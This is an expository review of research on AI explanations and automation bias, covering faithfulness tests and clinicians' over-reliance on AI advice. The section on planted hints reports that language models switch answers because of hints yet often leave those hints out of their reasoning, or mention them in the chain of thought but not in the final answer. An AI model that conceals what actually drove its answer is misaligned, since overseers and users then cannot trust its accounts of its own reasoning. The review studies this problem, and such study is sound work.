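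In the same experiment, some participants also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, participants who saw them were more likely to accept correct advice but caught 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the conclusions were hidden. When the conclusions differed, showing them had almost no effect. Agreement was not evidence of correctness, because the researchers had kept the advice 75% accurate whether or not the conclusions agreed. Both conclusions also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A doctor might react the same way to reading in a rationale that the scan and the blood tests "both support" a diagnosis, even if one model had interpreted both.

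### When the reader can follow the argument

The clearest result in favour of written rationales comes from logic questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The results imply that the AI was right on 60% of them. The table shows how often participants answered correctly:

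| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With experts' explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations were better at using correct predictions and at recovering from wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the AI, so they cannot have simply accepted all its predictions.

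The task probably helped, because an LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question. In this respect, it is closer to solving a maze than to judging whether a patient will develop cancer. Fok and Weld had classed written rationales for logic problems as explanations that do not allow verification, but this experiment suggests that some do. The explanations may also have helped partly by teaching people how to approach the questions, since those who saw only a prediction did badly and may not have known how. Even with the language model's explanations, participants gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions that the AI got wrong.

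Palod's participants read equally detailed explanations but lacked the knowledge to check them. The used-car buyers could compare an explanation with the photographs, but neither would show what similar cars sell for. A doctor reading the chain of thought behind a diagnosis may or may not be able to check its claims. A radiologist can check whether a mass has a smooth edge by looking at it. But to check whether a combination of findings makes lymphoma more likely than sarcoidosis, she needs long experience of both diseases or a source to consult.

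### Opening the evidence

Links to sources can give reviewers a way to check a written rationale, but only if they open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) added links to a language model's answers. People who saw the links relied less on wrong answers, but they clicked on at least one link in only 22% to 28% of cases. Warren and colleagues suspect that the links worked partly because the sources looked credible, not because of what the pages contained. If so, a respectable source attached to a wrong answer could mislead people.

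Warren and colleagues put the evidence inside the task instead. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict that referred to passages in the documents. Another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes how the explanations of certainty worked. The software first found phrases in the claim and the documents that agreed or conflicted, and the model then had to say how they affected its certainty. (Sun's thesis also reprints Warren and colleagues' experiment, so the two are not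 separate results.)

Participants accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they had an explanation of the certainty, and 35.5% when they had neither. These differences were not statistically significant. The acceptance rates for right verdicts were also similar, at 76.1%, 71.4% and 72.8%, so the explanations neither misled people nor helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups).

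The documents may be the reason. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. In free-text comments, some said they became suspicious when an explanation did not match the documents it referred to. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much difference they made. Choosing to do more research is also easier than overriding a recommendation, because the participant does not have to commit to a different answer.

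People read less of the evidence when they had an explanation. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Reading less did no measurable harm when the evidence was two short documents. A doctor reviewing a long patient record may have more reason to read only a good summary, and she would then miss whatever it left out.

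### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which physicians did read the sources. The researchers built a system that answers dermatology questions with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and citations, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. The researchers told them to judge the support separately from whether they thought the answer was right.

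Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no group that saw the system's answers without citations, so the citations may not have caused the improvement.

The physicians' judgements of the citations were closely related to what they did next. The table covers the cases in which only one of the two answers, the physician's first answer or the system's, was right.

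| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| System right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| System wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it, but gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when one did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive citations, so the citations may not fully explain the difference. A physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more likely both to see support in the source and to switch. The numbers are also small.

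Physicians had reason to give weight to a supportive citation. In the cases in the table, the system was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed supportive (121 of 144) and 67% of the time when none did (50 of 75). But some wrong answers also came with citations that seemed supportive, and a physician cannot identify those answers from the citation alone. For example, a guideline may recommend a drug for a patient's disease, while another page of it advises against the drug for patients like the one being treated.

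### When the software marks the error

Citations can also link to a calculation. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses records of website visits. If it states that 31.3% of visitors abandoned their shopping carts, a user can point at the number to see which visits the chatbot counted and how it calculated the percentage. In one experiment, 90 people whose work involved data analysis rated the accuracy of ten such statements, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the statements, a third also saw the computer code and its output, and a third saw the statements with citations.

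| | Statements only | With code | With citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the right ones. People who also saw citations rated the right ones clearly higher, but their display marked the errors in red in the statement and the calculation. Law and colleagues intend for a second AI agent to check the statements and find such errors first. The experiment therefore shows that people believe a clear warning with the figures beside it, but it doesn't show that they would find an unmarked error by following a citation or notice when the checking agent had missed one.

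The group with the code is a better test of unmarked evidence, because nothing in the code or its output was highlighted. Although 16 of the 30 people in this group had little or no coding experience, the group rated wrong statements well below right ones. Some of the errors required no programming to find. For example, one statement put the number of visits from the United States at over 2,000 times the number from Colombia, when the correct ratio was 1,844. Others were harder, such as a figure for visitors aged 45 to 70 that came from code with no age filter, where a reader had to notice the missing step. Law and colleagues measured how accurate the statements seemed to people, not what they would have done with them, so these ratings can't be converted into detection rates.

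### Evidence chosen to fit the answer

A system can quote real sources accurately and still mislead, because the model usually selects which evidence the reader sees, even when the reader can open sources that exist independently of it. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to evidence used out of context, but the researchers doubt that this would hold for longer or more complex documents. Some participants also trusted evidence more when it contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

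The mammography software could go wrong in this way even if its citations were accurate. To support an estimate of 3.1%, it might link to two good studies, one showing that dense breasts raise the risk of cancer and the other showing that a family history does. The doctor could confirm that both studies support what the rationale claims about them, but neither would show whether the two factors together justify an estimate more than three times the average.

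One remedy is evaluative AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller that Warren and colleagues describe. The software would give the evidence for and against each possible answer without making a recommendation. Palod's two-sided explanations were a modest version of this, but a language model wrote both sides and readers had no sources to open. Whoever builds such a system also has to decide what counts as evidence against an answer. For this patient, a model without information about the template might mention only that she is young or has never had a biopsy.

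A more useful source would give a number that the doctor could compare with the estimate. Suppose the rationale linked to a published table of risks for women of the patient's age, breast density and family history, and the table gave 1.3%. The doctor would see that the stated reasons explained less than half of the estimate and did not account for the recommendation, even though he had never heard of the template. The model might still be right, because it could have found something real that the table leaves out. The doctor could ask what else in her file might explain the rest of the estimate before ordering the scan.

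## How can we test whether an explanation reflects what the model did?

Testers can edit the input, retrain the model or randomize its weights, and then check whether the output or the explanation changes as it should. Such tests have revealed many explanations that had little to do with the model. But they require access to the model and often many cases, and a doctor reviewing a recommendation for one patient usually has neither.

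### Deleting or keeping the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for models that read text. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted answer for an input x, and let r be the part of x that the explanation highlights:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence in its prediction fell when the highlighted words were removed, so the model relied on them. Sufficiency near zero means those words alone produce almost the same prediction. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident without the words that supposedly led to its answer.

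Suppose the software in the invented mammography case highlights the words "heterogeneously dense", a radiologist's standard phrase for breasts with a lot of dense tissue. An analyst deletes only that phrase from the report and reruns the model. The estimate falls from 3.1% to 2.7%, so comprehensiveness is 0.4 percentage points. She then restores the phrase, deletes the rest of the report and gets 1.2%, so sufficiency is 1.9 points. The model seems to use the phrase, but the phrase explains little of the gap between the patient's 3.1% and the average of 0.9%. A doctor who saw only the highlight would probably think dense breasts were the main reason for the scan.

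Neither number shows the real cause, which is the clinic's report template. Deleting the template's stock phrases one at a time might not reveal it either, because the remaining phrases still identify the clinic.

The scores also need a baseline, because deleting any words may change the output. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in each text by importance, deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaged the drop in probability. For movie reviews, the average drop was 0.058 with a random ranking and 0.187 with a ranking from LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of an input and measures how the output changes.

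Attention weights set how much each word counts when a network combines the words. They agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked as evidence on five of the seven datasets, but had lower comprehensiveness on all seven. An explanation can therefore look more reasonable to people and still be a worse guide to what the model used, so asking doctors whether a highlight makes sense does not test its faithfulness.

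### Inputs unlike anything in training

A basic weakness of deletion is that the model never saw inputs like these during training. No radiologist writes a report that consists only of the words "heterogeneously dense". If the shortest reports in the training data mostly belonged to healthy women, the model might give a low estimate for any two-word report, and we could learn little about this phrase from the figure of 1.2%. Covering part of an image with a grey square causes the same problem. Baer and colleagues note that the results of such tests can depend on how the tester alters the input, and that different versions of the test can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

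One solution is to retrain the model on the edited data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the highest-ranked inputs from every case, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on data with the same inputs missing, a drop in accuracy suggests that those inputs carried useful information. The researchers repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each amount of deletion.

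Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it shows what a new model can do without certain inputs rather than what the original model did with them. If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. A mammography model retrained without half of the stock phrases could learn to rely on the other half and remain just as accurate, even if the original model had used them all. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the procedure persistently favours blurry attributions, so a method might score well for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

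### Changing one thing in a realistic way

The analyst could instead replace the suspect part of the input with something equally normal. She rewrites the patient's report in another clinic's template without changing any findings, and the estimate falls from 3.1% to 1.0%. The model has seen many reports in both templates, so unfamiliar data is unlikely to have caused the drop. The template therefore accounts for about 2.1 points of the patient's estimate, and an explanation that names dense breasts as the main reason is unfaithful.

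This test needs controls, because a rewrite can accidentally soften or omit a finding. The analyst should also reword the report within the original template, which should leave the estimate near 3.1%, and try templates from several other clinics. Repeating the test on a few hundred patients would show whether the effect is general.

The analyst can test the template only if she already suspects it, so developers could routinely swap details that should not matter, such as the report format, the hospital's name or the make of scanner. But if a model relies on a texture that people can't see, they may not know how to change it without changing something else.

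### Scrambling the model

Some explanations hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrawing the saliency map at each stage. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a great deal.

Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, changed when the researchers randomised the network. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values along the way, produced almost the same map however much of the network they randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map for a picture of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of which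 pixels counted for and against the answer no longer matched the original.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Its Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of the object, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

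A method that fails these tests is a poor choice for finding a model's faults, because it would draw a similar map for a model that had learned something else. Passing is weak evidence that a map is right, since the map can change with the weights and still be wrong about both models. Failing may not be conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained more than one object and only one determined the label, and it highlighted the right object.

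A rationale written by a separate language model, like the one in the invented case, fails by the same reasoning. If a risk model with random weights had produced 3.1%, the language model would have received the same information and could have written the same rationale.

### Planting a hint

A tester can also change one factor and check whether a chain of thought mentions it. For example, the tester asks a language model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

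Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that hints, such as an answer attributed to an expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still leave out something that affected the answer.

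Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions from exams in 57 academic subjects and a set of graduate-level science problems. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a user's stated opinion 53.9% of the time, but a hint that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

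The most important result for reviewers may be that, in a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers leave out most of the reasoning because they are short. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

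Recent commercial models still switch to planted answers. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than the versions Chen tested, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow them fairly often and rarely mention them. But users see a summary instead of the full chain of thought, and the summary may omit hints that the full version mentions.

### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

The percentages depend heavily on who or what judges whether a chain of thought mentions the hint. In a separate paper, Young (2026) applied three automated classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a user gave an opinion, one measure of agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Young argued that faithfulness is not an objective property that a single number can capture. Small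 differences between models in different studies therefore mean little.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that leaving out the hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful. A model performs a huge number of calculations in parallel, so any readable account must omit most of them and may be incomplete without being false. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing the models more computation raised the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. The researchers also found that a hint can change the written reasoning, and through it the answer, even if the text never mentions the hint. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

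This is a good reason not to call every omission a misrepresentation, but it doesn't help the doctor much. If the rationale leaves out the clinic's template, he misses the error whether the rationale is unfaithful or merely incomplete. The omission matters to him if knowing about the omitted factor would have changed his decision.

Testers can also edit the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose work Young summarises, cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning. They found that this dependence varied greatly between tasks.

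Newer methods examine the model's internal activity instead. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input, could predict whether the model would use a hint before the model wrote any reasoning. The probe did as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the internal activity at each step into words and train a classifier to recognise where the written reasoning differs from it. These methods could catch omissions that a reader of the text would miss, but they require access to the model's internal activity.

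### Do people notice wrong explanations?

In three experiments, people received right advice with wrong explanations. The results suggest that people often can't recognise a bad explanation, or that they notice it and accept the advice anyway, so reviewers may need these tests.

The largest study, *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), had 160 people classify buildings into one of three architectural styles. GPT-4o gave them advice that was always right, and the researchers prompted it to write explanations that either matched the advice or did not. A mismatched explanation might describe features of Art Deco when the advice was Art Nouveau. Each group had 40 people. Afterwards, participants classified six more buildings without help.

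| Help in the main task | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with right explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Because the advice was always right, every mistake in the three groups that received it was a false override. People overrode 14.0% of the advice with wrong explanations and 12.1% of the advice with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They could check the explanation against a description of each style at any time. Accepting the advice was the right decision, but people who accept advice just as readily when its explanation contradicts it are probably not using the explanation to check it.

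The researchers also argue that wrong explanations left people with less skill afterwards, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the final test, people who had been given right explanations scored 72.5% and those given wrong ones scored 63.3%, a difference that was significant only by a looser standard than usual (p = 0.085). People given wrong explanations did about as well as those who had received advice alone, but were worse at describing the styles in their own words.

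*Explanations considered harmful*, a 2024 study by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, found a clearer effect on decisions. In the study, 22 master's students in artificial intelligence worked on 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated version of ChatGPT. The advice was right for 13 puzzles, but six of those came with misleading explanations. In one, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but said the other words were colours when they were names of flowers. The students were significantly less accurate when right advice came with a misleading explanation, and the effect was largest for the weaker students.

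Participants' confidence did not fall significantly, which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the participants had not realised the explanations were misleading. This is plausible but uncertain, because a study of 22 people could miss a modest drop in confidence, and someone can notice a bad explanation and still feel sure of an answer. The misleading and sound explanations also accompanied different puzzles, so some of the difference in accuracy may be due to how hard the puzzles were.

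### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the factors that influenced each recommendation. In a small study, eight doctors chose doses for 40 patients, first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. Their doses differed from those chosen by a panel of specialists by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with the explanation added. The last improvement was not statistically significant.

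For ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones. They shuffled the factors and their scores so that they no longer matched, and had experts confirm that the results made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some instances reversed, especially for the junior clinicians. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a lower score could mean worse doses, less confidence or both. The score can't distinguish clinicians who were misled from those who lost confidence because they had spotted something wrong, which would be a good sign.

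The explanations that counted as correct in this study may not reflect what the model did, because He and colleagues had adjusted their attribution method to agree with medical knowledge. For instance, they discouraged it from reporting that a rise in blood glucose had lowered the recommended dose, since a doctor would expect the opposite. After the adjustments, the overlap between the factors that experts considered most important and the method's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. This makes the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. If the model lowered a patient's dose because her glucose had risen, a doctor would urgently need to know, and the adjusted explanation could hide it.

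### Does greater faithfulness help?

The line-graph experiment by Baer and colleagues also tested whether people predict a model's answers better when its explanations are more accurate. The heat maps had a 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap with the stretch of the graph that determined the AI's answer.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Named the AI's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
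| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted better with fully accurate heat maps than with those at 70% or 55%, so faithfulness mattered. But raising the overlap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A developer who improved a method from 55% to 70% could therefore report a much better faithfulness score while users were still close to guessing. Even with perfect heat maps, many participants did little better than chance. The study had no group without heat maps, so it's unclear whether the less accurate ones distracted people or just didn't help.

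Earlier studies compared real explanation methods and found even less of a connection. Baer and colleagues describe one by Colin and colleagues, in which methods with better faithfulness scores did not clearly help people predict a model's answers. For some sets of images, those methods seemed to make people's predictions worse. The methods also differed in how complicated their maps looked, which may explain these results.

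In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the simulated AI always followed the right rule, so an explanation that accurately described the AI also accurately described the task. The experiment therefore can't show whether a faithful explanation helps people recognise that a model is following a bad rule.

### What a pass means, and who can run the test

Suppose the maker of the mammography software replaces its attribution with one that names the clinic's template as the main reason for the 3.1% estimate. This explanation would pass the rewriting test. Suppose also that two women with identical records and reports attend the clinic. One lives nearby, while a genetics service referred the other because of a family history that nobody entered in her record. The model gives both women 3.1% for the same reason, so the explanation is equally faithful for both. Yet the scan is unnecessary for the first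 woman and may be sensible for the second. Any faithfulness test would give the same result for both recommendations, because the model's calculation is identical and the family history is not in its input.

Faithfulness tests are better suited to the US credit rules. If a lender says it refused credit because of a car's age, for example, an auditor could check that reason by changing the age and rerunning the model.

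Developers can run every test described here because they have the weights, the training data and thousands of cases. An outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs could still swap report templates or plant hints. A doctor usually has one finished recommendation and no way to rerun the model. Even if the software let him edit the report, he would have to guess what to change, and a few failed guesses could take longer than reviewing the patient's record. An auditor's results would be more useful to him, such as a notice, shown beside the estimate, that the model overestimates risk for many women whose reports use this clinic's template.

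## Why do trained professionals accept wrong recommendations, and what reduces it?

Professionals accept wrong recommendations largely because the advice is usually right and checking it can take as much work as doing the task themselves. Experience helps somewhat, but in one trial, doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still followed its wrong recommendations. Asking people to think before they see the advice reduced over-reliance in an experiment, and marking doubtful cases has improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

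### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

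| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The software could also display a heat map, the kind of explanation that did little to help clinicians in Jabbour's trial. No group worked without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own. The figures in the last column may understate the detection rate, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and then choose another wrong category. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40.

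A smaller study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, did measure how readers performed without AI. Ten readers assessed 60 mammograms without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. Missing a cancer that the tool has not marked is an error of omission.

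False alarms had the opposite effect. Of 14 normal mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. The tool gave each region a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, where the highest score was 35, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region without AI, but only two did with it.

False alarms from AI can mislead less experienced readers of medical scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

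AI can help radiologists find more cancers overall while also making them more likely to miss the ones it misses. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had put serious errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's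 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning across the six cases, and those whose advice contained the planted errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted loss in those cases was about 23 points. The leading diagnosis was also right less often among physicians who received the errors (76.1% versus 90.5%).

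Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so the loss is measured relative to good advice, not to the physicians' unaided judgement.

Doctors may rely less on AI in real consultations, where they can question and examine the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the clinical notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's assessment. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

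### When patients' outcomes contradict the model

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors stop trusting a model once they see that its predictions are wrong. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an invented drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

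The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
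|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. They gave the effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. A physician who compared only the groups' overall recovery rates would have thought the AI was right. To find the error, she had to compare the recovery rates among treated patients, which were 70% in both groups.

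That cannot explain the second experiment, in which both groups recovered equally often. But Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Still, even if it was sensible to defer to the AI when choosing a treatment, that does not justify rating a useless drug as moderately effective after seeing 60 outcomes.

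### The cost of checking

Physicians may also defer to machines no more than they defer to people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. An explanation of over-reliance therefore needs to cover advice from people as well as machines.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh, not always consciously, the effort of checking advice against what they expect to gain. If so, an explanation will reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking substantially easier.

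In one experiment, participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawing made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people with the drawing accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Those mazes were hard to solve from scratch, so checking the drawn path saved much more work than it did in the smaller ones.

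In a second study, the explanation was a written list of every move in the path, such as "left, up, right", but people had to trace the moves on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people given no explanation. So a written rationale can contain everything a reviewer needs and still not reduce over-reliance, because using it takes too much work.

The researchers also made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but the display had already marked the error for them, as the red markings did in Law and colleagues' chatbot. In another study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so the expected benefit of checking also mattered.

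These participants were lay people solving puzzles, but the same reasoning may apply to professionals. To check a suggested BI-RADS category, a radiologist has to read the mammogram, which is the whole task. Sánchez hypothesizes that doctors benefit more from software that marks a spot than from software that suggests a diagnosis, because they can check a marked spot quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

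Extra effort also helps only when the evidence is available to the reviewer. In the invented mammography case, paying the doctor more to be careful would only make him reread a file that doesn't show the template's influence.

### Rare errors, anchoring and time

The more accurate a model is, the less a reviewer gains from each check. Suppose checking a recommendation takes three minutes and reveals an error half the time when there is one. If 30% of recommendations are wrong, as in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, a doctor finds an error every 20 minutes of checking, on average. If 1% are wrong, she finds one every ten hours. She might reasonably decide to spend that time on other patients, although a patient with a wrong recommendation would still suffer. Experiments with many errors may therefore underestimate how often busy doctors skip the check.

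Another possible cause is anchoring, in which people who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, even if they check. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was higher than the correct category. Either anchoring or a decision not to check could explain this result, and the remedies differ. Easier checks help people who skip checks to save effort, while people who anchor may need to form their own view before they see the advice.

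Lack of time makes both problems worse, which is partly why the FDA excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. The registered protocol of a later trial, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, also lists fatigue during long shifts and financial incentives for speed. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the 44 physicians had 75 minutes for six cases and still did worse when the advice contained errors.

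### Making people think first

Designers can interrupt quick acceptance with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three of these. Participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and replaced it with something similar. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. In one design, people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

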